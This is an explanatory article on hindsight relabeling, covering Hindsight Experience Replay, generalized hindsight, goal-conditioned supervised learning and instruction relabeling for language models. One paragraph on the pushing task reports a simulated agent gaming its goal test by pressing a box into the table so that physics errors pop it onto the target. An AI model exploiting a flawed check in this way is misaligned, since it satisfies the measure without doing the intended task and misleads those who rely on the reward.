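# Hindsight relabeling: rewriting instructions to match what a model did

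## What it means to relabel an instruction after the fact

Hindsight relabeling turns failed attempts into training data. When a model's output does not fulfil its instruction, the trainers keep the output and replace the instruction with one that the output does fulfil, so the attempt becomes a correct example of a different task. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave the practice its present form in robotics, and researchers have since applied it to language models and to agents built on them. Some now make the same edit for a different reason. When the training outputs contain a bad habit, they rewrite the prompt to ask for that habit explicitly, hoping that the model will not adopt it as its default.

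Both uses rely on the fact that training teaches a model what to produce in a given context, which includes the instruction. Changing the instruction therefore changes what the model learns, even if the output stays identical.

### What training does with an instruction and an output

A language model assigns probabilities to text. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these along the way gives the probability of a whole output. With $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the output, in logarithms:

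$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to raise $\log p(y \mid x)$ for each pair of instruction $x$ and response $y$. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the trainer masks the instruction's tokens, so the model learns to produce $y$ conditioned on $x$ but does not learn to produce $x$.

Fine-tuning of this kind raises the likelihood of every pair, good or bad, so someone has to make sure beforehand that the pairs are worth imitating.

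Reinforcement learning works without such a collection. The model produces the outputs itself, and a number, the reward, scores each of them. In this vocabulary the model is a policy: a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives a probability to each action $a$ in a state $s$. For a language model the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome, is a trajectory. Lambert boils a large family of algorithms down to one shape:

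$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the action more likely when $\Psi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If $\Psi$ equals 1 for every output in a fixed dataset, this is the supervised update. The two methods therefore differ mainly in where the outputs come from and whether an output's weight can be zero or negative.

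Many tasks have a sparse reward, which the model earns only for complete success. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several attempts at the same instruction, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. As Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training, because every reward equals the average. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, about 92% of groups fail entirely ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$).

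### Goals, and data gathered under another goal

Relabeling also requires a policy that takes its goal as an input, called a goal-conditioned policy and written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of someone who passes the dentist on the way to the supermarket. The walk is also a successful example of "walk to the dentist" and a negative example for "walk to the office", although the walker was thinking of neither. Relabeling the walk is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the policy picks, but not what those actions do.

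*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an instruction-following language model in the same way, as a goal-conditioned policy that emits tokens to reach the goal given by the instruction.

A drawback of relabeling is that it makes data off-policy, even when the model generated them a minute ago. On-policy data come from the current policy under the instruction it is now learning from. Off-policy data come from a different policy, or from the same policy under a different instruction. (Lambert notes that people who tune language models often stretch "on-policy" to cover anything from a recent version of the same model.) Relabeling changes the instruction, and the model's distribution over actions under the original instruction, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, generally differs from its distribution under the new one, $\pi(a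 \mid s, g')$.

Supervised fine-tuning can use relabeled data directly. The policy gradient needs a correction, because it is an average over the outputs that the policy would produce under the new instruction, and a relabeled output was produced under the old one. One remedy is to weight each output by $\pi(y \mid x') / \pi(y \mid x)$, the ratio of its probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old. Another is to use an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn the value of an action from data collected by any policy.

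### One failed poem

Suppose the original instruction $x$ is "Write a three-line poem without the letter e", and the model writes:

> Dawn light falls on a hill,
> birds wait, calm and still,
> a cold wind drifts through corn,
> and so a day is born.

There is no e in it, and there are four lines. Under a sparse reward the poem earns nothing.

The trainer can discard the poem. Many pipelines sample many outputs, keep those that pass and fine-tune on them, which keeps wrong examples out of the dataset. But a weak model seldom passes, and discarding this poem would also discard twenty-three consecutive words without the letter "e", which were hard to get.

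The trainer can also penalize the poem under $x$ with a negative $\Psi$, which is warranted for the poem as an answer to $x$. But the penalty applies to the whole text, including the word choices that kept the e out, and doesn't indicate what the model should have written instead. The update shifts probability from this poem to other outputs, some of which may break both requirements.

The trainer can instead keep the poem, attach a hindsight instruction $x'$, "Write a four-line poem without the letter e", and raise $\log p(y \mid x')$. The relabeler (the formula, program, person or other model that writes the new instruction) could also have dropped the line count and written "Write a poem without the letter e". Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop requirements in this way in *Replay Failures as Successes*. Their instructions consist of a task and a list of requirements. They delete the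 requirements that the response missed and give it a reward of 1 for meeting the rest.

Relabeling can be combined with punishment. The original pair then stays in the training data with its original reward, so the update can lower the poem's probability under $x$ while raising it under $x'$. Because the two instructions differ only in the requirement the model missed, this targets the mistake much more precisely than the penalty alone.

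### The new instruction has to be true

The new pair is a valid example only if $x'$ is true of $y$. Andrychowicz and colleagues state the condition formally. Every goal $g$ comes with a test $f_g$ that returns 1 for the states that satisfy $g$ and 0 for all others. The relabeler is a mapping $m$ from states to goals such that

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

So the state that the attempt reached must pass the test for whatever goal the relabeler names. For the poem, this means $f_{x'}(y) = 1$, which a program can check by counting lines and searching for the letter e.

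A false label directly harms training. If "three-line" stayed in the instruction, the poem would train the model to write four lines when asked for three, and fine-tuning would reinforce this pair as strongly as a correct one.

How hard the condition is to meet depends on the kind of goal. If the goal is a position on a table, the mapping returns the place where the object ended up. If the goal is a sentence and the evidence is a video, another model has to work out what happened, and it can be wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) will usually come up with *some* instruction when asked to describe a robot's attempt, even if the arm only moved by accident. They therefore let the model answer that the robot accomplished nothing, and they put each new label through a separate check. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) relabels the runs of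 software agents and counts a hindsight instruction as valid only if what the agent observed supports every factual claim the instruction implies.

Several instructions can accurately fit the same output. "Write a poem that mentions corn", "Write four lines of text" and "Write something" can all fit the same poem. "Write something" fits any output, so pairing it with one teaches the model nothing about following instructions. The relabeler's choice among accurate instructions determines which property of the output the model will learn to connect with a request.

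Instruction backtranslation also fits an instruction to an existing text, but it doesn't start from a model's failed attempt. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took passages that people had written on the web and used a "backward" model, trained to estimate $p(x \mid y)$, to generate an instruction that each passage could answer. The passages had no earlier instruction to replace, and the method brings in outputs that the model might never have produced, while relabeling reuses outputs that it already produces.

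### A true label on a poor demonstration

The relabeled instruction $x'$, "Write a four-line poem without the letter e", accurately describes the poem about the hill, but it would describe four lines of doggerel without an e just as accurately. A program that only counts lines and looks for an e would also accept "la la la" on four lines. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole output, so the model learns to satisfy $x'$ the way this output did, including its clichés.

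The walk has the same problem. If the walker took a long detour to the dentist, "walk to the dentist" is a true label for a bad route. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that the usual relabeling, with the state actually reached, is optimal under a reward of $-\infty$ for ending anywhere other than the goal and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, all trajectories that end at the goal are equally good, regardless of how long they took or what damage they did along the way. The paper adds that people rarely care about success measured this way.

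In their work on backtranslation, Li and colleagues generated instructions for about 502,000 passages and found that fine-tuning on the resulting pairs without any selection did not improve instruction following, however many pairs they added. When they kept only the pairs that the model itself had rated highly, performance rose steadily with the amount of data. They attribute this to both noise in the generated instructions and the mixed quality of web text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of false labels from that of poor demonstrations. Still, it is fairly strong evidence against generating a plausible instruction for every text and training on all the resulting pairs.

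Ding guards against the same thing in agents. His pipeline discards runs with major errors, such as contradictory reasoning or made-up observations, before any relabeling. Some of those runs surely achieved something that a new instruction could describe accurately, but they would still have been bad training examples.

### What carries over to the original instruction

Training on $(x', y)$ raises $p(y \mid x')$. But the user still wants three lines, and the training objective has no term for what the model should do given $x$.

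If a model kept a separate table of probabilities for every instruction, training under $x'$ would leave its behavior under $x$ unchanged, while a model that ignored instructions would change identically under both. Real networks share parameters across instructions and fall somewhere in between, so the effect on $x$ depends on what the network has learned to treat $x$ and $x'$ as having in common. Finding this out takes an experiment, because it can't be determined from the pair alone. In the poem's case, the model might carry over practice at avoiding the e, which would help with the original request, and a habit of writing four lines, which would hurt.

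A trainer who relabels failures wants what the model learns under $x'$ to carry over to $x$, but a trainer who uses the same edit to write a bad habit into the prompt does not want the habit to carry over.

Relabeling can also skew the mix of goals in the training data. *Hindsight Planner* (2024) distinguishes the distribution $p$ of goals that users want from the distribution $q$ of goals that the policy reaches. Relabeling optimizes for $q$, and the best policy for $q$ can be a poor one for $p$, particularly when samples are few. If the model nearly always writes four lines, its relabeled dataset will have many requests for four lines and hardly any for three.

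People who build these methods mostly grant this. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang and colleagues concede that their relabeled samples may not help a model learn to satisfy the original instruction in full, and claim only that a model can learn something about the parts from them. Xu and colleagues report a more encouraging case, in which a simulated robot that initially never managed to close a microwave learned to do so after training that included its own relabeled failures. Some of those failures had been relabeled as pulling the door *open*. They hypothesize that the policy reused what it had learned about the door and about the concept "open", the opposite of what the task required. Andrychowicz and colleagues relied on much the same hypothesis in 2017, that a neural network which practices reaching many goals can learn to reach one it has never reached.

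## Missed targets as training data in Hindsight Experience Replay

Practice at one goal can help with another only if the policy takes the goal as an input, and researchers had built such policies well before 2017. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing and reported that knowledge transferred well from one goal to another. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single function to estimate long-term reward from the state and the goal, and it generalized to goals not seen in training.

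Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI built on the 2015 design to address a problem it left unsolved. With sparse rewards, nearly every early attempt fails, so the function has almost nothing to learn from. They compare this to hockey practice, where a shot that misses the net on the right is a failure but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

### Goals, values and the replay buffer

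In the paper's robot tasks, a goal $g$ is a point in space. The goal test $f_g(s)$ is 1 when the object lies within a fixed tolerance of that point, and $m(s)$, which maps a state to a goal that it satisfies, is the object's position. A goal can specify only part of the state. For example, if the state is a point $(x, y)$ and the goal is a particular value of $x$, then $m((x,y)) = x$.

The test also fixes the reward. For an action $a$ that takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$,

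$$r(s, a, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f_g(s') = 1 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that never reaches its goal therefore earns −1 at every step, whether it came close or not.

The value function $Q(s, a, g)$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step (0.98 in the paper). Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate this function. For each recorded step, it moves the network's estimate of $Q(s, a, g)$ toward the target

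$$y = r(s, a, g) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. To act, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and occasionally a random one.

The learner stores the recorded steps in a large replay buffer and draws random batches from it. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the goal. The learner can reuse a step many times, long after the policy that produced it has changed.

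### The algorithm, step by step

1. The trainer samples a goal $g$ and a starting state $s_0$.
2. The policy receives $g$ as part of its input and acts until the attempt ends in some state $s_T$. Random noise in the actions provides exploration.
3. For every step of the attempt, the algorithm computes the reward under $g$ and stores the step with $g$ attached.
4. The algorithm picks one or more additional goals $g'$. In the simplest version there is just one, $g' = m(s_T)$, the goal that the final state satisfies. For each $g'$ it recomputes the reward of the same step and stores another copy with $g'$ in place of $g$.
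5. The learner draws batches from the buffer, original and relabeled copies mixed together, and updates its networks. Then the trainer samples a new goal.

Only the fourth step is new. It changes the goal and the reward but leaves the states and actions alone. Because the original copy stays in the buffer, the learner also trains on the failure to reach $g$. Some implementations relabel steps when they draw a batch instead of when they store the steps. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) describes the method this way, with a fixed probability that each drawn step gets a new goal.

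### Three bits

The paper's first test is an artificial puzzle. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a particular row.

Suppose $n = 3$, the agent starts at 000 and the goal is 111. The agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, which takes it to 100, 110 and finally 010. It has missed 111, so the final state, 010, becomes the hindsight goal.

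| Step | Action | Reward under goal 111 | Reward under goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 → 100 | flip first bit | −1 | −1 |
| 100 → 110 | flip second bit | −1 | −1 |
| 110 → 010 | flip first bit | −1 | 0 |

With 111 as the goal, all three rewards are identical, so they don't distinguish useful flips from useless ones. With 010 as the goal, the last flip earns 0 instead of $-1$. If the attempt ends when it reaches the goal, the target for that flip is also 0. Repeated updates then pass this value back to the earlier flips, giving the second a value of $-1 + \gamma \cdot 0 = -1$ and the first a value of $-1 + \gamma \cdot (-1) = -1.98$.

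This attempt is a poor demonstration of how to reach 010, since flipping the second bit alone would have done it. A learner that copied the attempt would copy the detour too, but Q-learning can avoid it. Once any attempt has tried flipping the second bit from 000, that action gets a value of 0 under goal 010, and the agent will prefer it to the longer route, which has a value of −1.98.

### Why the swap is legitimate

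The swap is legitimate for the same reason as relabeling the walk to the supermarket: the environment draws the next state from a distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which has no $g$ in it. The relabeled steps are off-policy, but Q-learning can use them. The Q-learning target takes the recorded action as given, asks what followed from it, and then fills in the best next action from the network's own estimates. At no point does it need the recorded action to be one that the policy would have chosen under $g'$. (It does matter if the outcome depended on luck, because picking the goal after seeing the outcome makes lucky steps look dependable.)

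Recomputing the reward also means that the trainer could attach a goal the attempt did not reach and the data would still be correct, which is not true of fine-tuning on relabeled text. If the three flips are relabeled with 101, the rewards are −1, −1, −1, which is accurate but nearly useless. So the relabeler uses $m(s)$ to make sure that some of the rewards differ from −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that at least half of the replayed attempts contain such rewards when each attempt goes into the buffer once with its original goal and once with its final state.

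### From 13 bits to 50

Ordinary deep Q-learning solved the bit puzzle for up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it solved up to 50. A row of 13 bits has 8,192 possible states and a row of 50 has about $10^{15}$, while an attempt lasts only as many steps as there are bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that rewarding the ordinary agent for visiting new states would not help, because no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of so many states.

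The puzzle is almost ideal for relabeling, though, because the right move for every goal is to flip a bit that differs from it. A network that learns this rule from the goals it happened to reach can apply it to all the others. The result shows that relabeling can get learning started where the reward alone cannot, but it doesn't show how far practice carries over when different goals require different skills.

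### A simulated arm

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The actions were continuous movements, so Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced deep Q-learning with a relative of it, deep deterministic policy gradient, in which one network estimates $Q$ and another learns to output the action that $Q$ rates highest. There were three tasks:

- **Pushing.** The arm, with its fingers locked, moves a box to a target on the table.
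- **Sliding.** The arm hits a puck so that it comes to rest at a target beyond the arm's reach.
- **Pick-and-place.** The arm grasps a box and lifts it to a target in the air.

An attempt succeeded if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. Without relabeling, the learner solved none of the three tasks. A bonus for reaching rarely visited states produced some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabeling and the best method of choosing hindsight goals, the learner solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs. Training took about two and a half hours on eight processor cores for pushing and pick-and-place, and six hours for sliding.

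The learner did get some help in pick-and-place, where half of the training attempts started from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop these starts if some of the targets lay on the table.

The pushing task also needed a change to its reward. The simulator allows objects to sink slightly into each other, and the agent learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces popped it out onto the target. This counted as a success because the goal test checked only the box's position. No choice of hindsight goal would have prevented this, because every label was accurate. The team instead added a penalty for penetration depth, so the reward in that experiment did not depend only on whether the box reached the target.

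### One goal, and a reward for getting closer

Relabeling trains the learner on goals other than the original one, but a user often cares about only a single goal. To test whether relabeling still helps in that case, Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with the same target in every attempt. The learner with relabeling did far better than the one without, which is direct evidence that practice on hindsight goals helps with the original goal, at least when all the goals are positions of one object. They also found that learning was faster when the targets varied between attempts, so they recommend training on many goals even when the user needs only one.

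The usual alternative to relabeling is a shaped reward, which pays the agent for partial progress. In the bit puzzle, paying according to the distance between the current row and the goal would solve the problem, as the paper acknowledges. On the arm it failed. The team tried rewards of the form

$$r = \lambda \, |g - s_{\text{object}}|^p - |g - s'_{\text{object}}|^p,$$

where $s_{\text{object}}$ and $s'_{\text{object}}$ are the object's positions before and after the action, and $\lambda$ and $p$ are settings. None of these rewards led to a solution of any task, with relabeling or without it. The paper offers two explanations. Reducing the distance at every step is not the same objective as finishing within a few centimeters of the target. And a shaped reward punishes an agent for moving the box the wrong way, so an agent that is still clumsy can learn to leave the box alone, which the team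 saw happen in some runs.

These shaped rewards were simple formulas, and the paper notes that successful ones for such tasks are usually more complicated. The results show that relabeling spares the designer the difficult work of designing a complicated reward, but they are weak evidence that sparse rewards are better in general.

### Four ways of choosing the goal

An attempt passes through many states, and each can serve as a correct goal label. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing these goals. Three of them attach $k$ goals to every step, so $k$ sets the ratio of relabeled to original data.

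- *Final* uses the state in which the attempt ended.
- *Future* draws $k$ random states that came later in the same attempt than the step in question.
- *Episode* draws $k$ random states from anywhere in the same attempt.
- *Random* draws $k$ random states from everything seen in training so far.

In the three-bit example, the *future* strategy could assign 100, 110 or 010 as the goal for the first flip, but only 010 for the last. The *episode* strategy could also assign 100 as the goal for the last flip, even though the agent had already left that state on the previous flip.

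Every strategy except *random* solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of $k$, but only *future* came close to solving sliding. *Future* with $k$ at 4 or 8 gave the best results overall. Performance fell when $k$ rose above 8 because, according to the paper, too little of the original data remained in the buffer. At $k = 8$, only one copy in nine is original.

Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to achieve. The weak results of the *random* strategy support this conclusion. Like the other strategies, *random* changes the goal and recomputes the reward correctly, so the benefit cannot come merely from having more labels per step. But it draws goals from the whole of training, and the attempt being relabeled never reached most of them.

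### Onto a physical robot

The team then ran the pick-and-place policy trained with *future* and $k = 4$ on a real arm, with no further training. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had received only exact positions in the simulator, and small errors in the estimated position of the real box caused failures. After retraining with random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5 trials.

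Ten trials are a small sample. If retraining had made no difference, the seven successes would still be split this favorably between the trials before and after retraining about one time in twelve. The policy also didn't control the real arm directly. A separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image at the start of each trial. The policy then acted inside the simulator, and the real arm copied the simulated arm's joint angles. The demonstration shows that the learned movements were physically realistic enough to work, but not that the policy could watch a real box and correct its own mistakes.

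### A curriculum that nobody designed

Researchers sometimes order a neural network's training tasks from easy to hard by hand. Relabeling produces a similar order as a by-product, which Andrychowicz and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so its hindsight goals are ones random movement can reach. As the policy improves, its attempts end in places that are harder to reach, and these become the new hindsight goals. Packer and colleagues add that the relabeled goals become increasingly likely to lie near the ones the agent was given.

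The curriculum can stall if the arm never touches the box. The box then ends where it began, so the hindsight goal is its starting position, every step earns 0, and the agent learns nothing about pushing. More generally, *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out that the method can teach only about goals on the path the agent took, and these paths cover a smaller fraction of the goals as the state space grows.

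In *Competitive Experience Replay*, Liu, Trott and colleagues (2019) make the related objection that relabeling assumes practice on arbitrary goals will generalize to the intended ones, and leaves exploration as hard as before. Their method trains two agents on the same task. When both visit the same state, agent A loses reward and agent B gains it, which pushes A toward states B has not visited. In mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, relabeling and competition each improved on the plain learner, and the two together did best. On twelve robotic tasks, adding competition improved on relabeling alone wherever relabeling had not already reached its ceiling, with the clearest gains on hard tasks such as turning a pen in a simulated hand. These gains suggest that relabeling alone does not solve the exploration problem.

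The method also depends on telling the policy its goal. Packer and colleagues studied agents that must infer a hidden task from their recent experience. Giving every step in a batch its own hindsight goal fails for these agents, because the network that infers the task needs experiences that all come from one task. One of their two solutions takes the steps from a single attempt and gives them all the same hindsight goal.

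### Choosing the task that the behavior suits best

An attempt to reach a position either succeeds or fails, but success at many other tasks is a matter of degree. A robot might have to reach a point, stay away from an obstacle and save energy, with a weight on each, and every setting of the weights is a different task. Any attempt gets some score on all of these tasks, so a relabeler can't select the one that the attempt completed.

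Labeling each attempt with the task on which it scored highest fails when some tasks give higher scores than others. Suppose attempts usually score between 80 and 100 on "run fast" and between 0 and 10 on "save energy". If one attempt scores 82 and 9, the rule would label it "run fast", even though it was nearly the worst at that task. Every other attempt would get the same label. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* also notes that such a rule assigns most attempts to the easiest task.

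Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the attempt with other attempts instead. Their relabeler samples $K$ candidate tasks at random. For each candidate $\psi$ it computes the total reward $R(\tau \mid \psi)$ of the new attempt $\tau$, along with the rewards that $N$ earlier attempts $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ would have earned on the same task. The new attempt's percentile is

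$$\hat{P}(\tau, \psi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[ R(\tau \mid \psi) \ge R(\tau_j \mid \psi) \right],$$

the fraction of earlier attempts that it equals or beats. The task with the highest percentile becomes the label. In the example above that is "save energy".

When several candidates tie, the relabeler picks the one with the largest advantage, $R(\tau \mid \psi) - V(s_0, \psi)$, where $V(s_0, \psi)$ is the current policy's expected reward on that task from the starting state. A version that needs less compute skips the percentile and uses only the advantage.

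The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which observes behavior and infers the reward that the behavior was maximizing. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, from the same year, derives a formula along these lines. It gives task $\psi$ to attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi) \, \exp\big( R(\tau \mid \psi) - \log Z(\psi) \big),$$

where $p(\psi)$ is how common the task is and $\log Z(\psi)$ is roughly the best score that any policy could achieve on it, plus a bonus for varied behavior. Subtracting that term corrects for easy tasks and generous scales. The paper proves that labels chosen this way never fit the attempts worse, by its measure, than the original ones, and that relabeling stops mattering once the policy is optimal, since every attempt then already carries the right label.

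### Chosen labels against random ones

Li and colleagues tested Generalized Hindsight in five simulated environments, including one with a running robot whose tasks put different weights on speed, rotation, height and energy. They compared it with training without relabeling and with relabeling by randomly drawn tasks. Where a task included a target position, they also compared it with Hindsight Experience Replay, which could relabel only that position. Over ten runs each, both versions of Generalized Hindsight learned faster and reached higher final scores than all the alternatives, in some cases with a fifth of the experience.

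In one example, a point moves toward a target along a curved path, and the task also specifies an obstacle to avoid. Hindsight Experience Replay moves the target to the end of the path and leaves the obstacle where it was. Random relabeling puts the obstacle anywhere. Generalized Hindsight puts it inside the curve, the only place where it makes the curved path better than a straight line, so the path becomes a good example of going around an obstacle.

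Li and colleagues also checked the labels directly. They ran a fully trained policy on 1,000 tasks and used each relabeler to infer the task from the behavior, choosing among 100 random candidates. The percentile rule came fairly close, with some noise. The advantage rule was slightly more precise except on tasks with a large weight on energy, where the estimates of $V$ were probably too coarse to tell tasks apart. Picking the task with the highest raw reward did poorly.

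That check used good behavior, but early in training all attempts are bad, so a high percentile means only that an attempt was less bad than earlier ones. The relabeler also has to score every earlier attempt on every candidate, which made the percentile version much slower than the rest in the two most complex environments.

Even with ordinary goals, an attempt can be relabeled in more than one way. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) compares three versions of Hindsight Experience Replay that differ only in how they define the hindsight goal. One stays close to the original method, and the other two use the internal structure of the goal to get more informative examples from the same attempt.

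Matthews and colleagues avoid the choice. Their network outputs a value for every goal at once, so each step can update all the values in a single pass. With 512 goals in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and exploring dungeons, this ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal per step. Relabeling every step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than their method.

On the full game, hindsight relabeling improved the underlying algorithm slightly, and updating all goals improved it much more. On a simpler version with 136 goals, hindsight relabeling did better. Matthews and colleagues suspect that a network that must produce outputs for every goal has too little capacity for each one, and the all-goals network did often perform worse than the standard methods on easy goals. They got their best results by using it to train a second, ordinary goal-conditioned network. For the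 goal of holding one piece of coal, the all-goals network learned a crude solution early, and the ordinary network then learned from its successes.

This is consistent with the poor results of random labels, because a handful of random goals will usually miss the informative ones, while the full set always contains them. Using the full set only works if it is finite and small enough for the network to have a separate output for each goal. With a very large set of goals, such as everything a person could ask for in words, some method still has to pick the label.

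## Imitating relabeled attempts and why it can settle on a poor policy

Hindsight Experience Replay needs a value function, which is hard to train because training can become unstable and is sensitive to small changes in settings. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta et al., 2019) describes a method that doesn't need one. It trains the policy to copy each relabeled attempt as if it were an expert's demonstration of how to reach the state where the attempt ended. The objective is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, with a goal in place of the instruction and actions in place of tokens.

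### Sample, relabel, imitate, repeat

The method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, is a loop:

1. The trainer samples a goal $g$, and the current policy pursues it for $T$ steps.
2. For every step $t$ and every later state $s_{t+h}$ in the attempt, the algorithm stores an example: in state $s_t$, with $s_{t+h}$ as the goal and $h$ steps left, take action $a_t$.
3. The trainer fits the policy to all the examples collected so far by maximizing the average of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g = s_{t+h}, h)$.
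4. The updated policy makes the next attempts.

The three-flip attempt from the bit puzzle (000, 100, 110, 010) yields six examples, and a 50-step attempt yields more than a thousand. In one of the six, the action for reaching 010 from 000 in three steps is to flip the first bit. The imitator copies this detour, which Q-learning can avoid.

Ghosh and colleagues accept this because of how they define success. Their objective is

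$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[ P(s_T = g) \right],$$

the probability that the agent is at the goal when the attempt ends. By this measure every attempt, detours included, looks like an optimal demonstration for its own final state.

### The lower bound and its conditions

It isn't obvious that a policy should improve by imitating all of its own attempts, most of which are bad. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it does because the imitation objective is a lower bound on $J$. Let $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ be the imitation objective when only final states serve as labels, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that collected the data. Then

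$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is the largest distance between the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in any situation (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap).

The proof starts with a learner that imitates only the attempts that reached their original goal. Earlier theory shows that this improves a policy as long as the policy stays close to the one that made the attempts, which is where the $\alpha$ term comes from. The proof then adds the failed attempts under their hindsight goals. Because a log-probability is never positive, the extra terms can only lower the total, and the result is the imitation objective.

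The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With $T = 50$, as in the paper's experiments, the penalty is $9{,}800\,\alpha^2$. $J$ ranges from 0 to 1, so to keep the penalty below 0.1, the new policy can differ from the old one by at most about 0.003. The learner can also raise the bound by getting better at copying failures without improving at the original goals. The slack from relabeling vanishes, according to the paper, if no attempt fails or if failed and successful attempts look alike, but neither is likely early in training.

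A second theorem gives a stronger guarantee but applies only when an action in a given state always has the same result. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ also gives every action some probability, then the policy that is best at imitation is also best at reaching goals. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it in every situation has a success probability less than $\varepsilon T$ lower, where $T$ is the number of steps, so an error of 0.1% per step lowers the success rate by at most 5 percentage points over 50 steps. The theorem holds because, without randomness, an action that was once part of a route to $g$ can always be part of one again.

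### Results on five simulated tasks

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on moving a point through four rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in a simple video game, opening a cabinet door and turning a valve with a robotic claw. They ran each task five times and compared the method with hindsight replay on a newer value-based algorithm and with proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that did not relabel. Imitation did much better than both alternatives at pushing the block and turning the valve, and slightly better at landing. It did slightly worse than proximal policy optimization at opening the door, where exploring is easier.

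Repeating the process mattered, since learning was much slower when a random policy collected all the data. Performance also fell when the labels came only from states at most three steps ahead. Across nine configurations, the method was less sensitive to settings than hindsight replay. The learned routes were fairly direct even though the objective doesn't reward short ones. Ghosh and colleagues suspect the routes are direct because a single network has to serve every number of remaining steps.

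They also compared imitation with hindsight policy gradients, which correct for the changed goal by weighting each attempt with a ratio of probabilities. On an easy reaching task, the weighted method needed more than a million samples to run reliably. Imitation learned faster and ended closer to the goal. The ratios give the right correction on average, but they vary so much that learning is slow.

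### What the imitator copies

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, supervised training reproduces the frequencies in the data. Given state $s$ and goal $g$, the imitator takes action $a$ as often as $a$ occurred among the attempts that passed through $s$ and later reached $g$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s, g \text{ reached}) = \frac{b(a \mid s) \, P(g \text{ reached} \mid s, a)}{\sum_{a'} b(a' \mid s) \, P(g \text{ reached} \mid s, a')}.$$

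Here $b(a \mid s)$ is how often the policy took action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over all the goals the trainer commanded. It is an average because relabeling discards the original goal, so an attempt at $h$ that ended at $g$ counts as a demonstration for $g$ just like an attempt aimed at $g$.

Suppose there is a single choice between two actions. Action A reaches goal $g$ with probability 0.2 and goal $h$ with probability 0.8, and action B does the reverse. The trainer commands both goals equally often, and the untrained policy picks at random, so $b$ is one half for each action. For an imitator asked to reach $g$,

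$$P(B \mid g) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

It succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, while always choosing B would succeed 80% of the time. It chooses A 20% of the time because A sometimes reaches $g$ by luck, and nothing in the data distinguishes those attempts from good demonstrations.

Another round of training doesn't help. The new policy chooses B 80% of the time for $g$ and A 80% of the time for $h$, so averaged over both goals it still takes each action half the time. Since $b$ is unchanged, the formula gives 80% again. Imitation would make even the best possible starting policy worse. If the first attempts came from a policy that always chose B for $g$ and A for $h$, $b$ would again be one half, and one round of imitation would lower the success rate from 80% to 68%.

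Without randomness, A always reaches $h$ and B always reaches $g$. Then A never occurs among the attempts that reached $g$, and the imitator chooses B every time.

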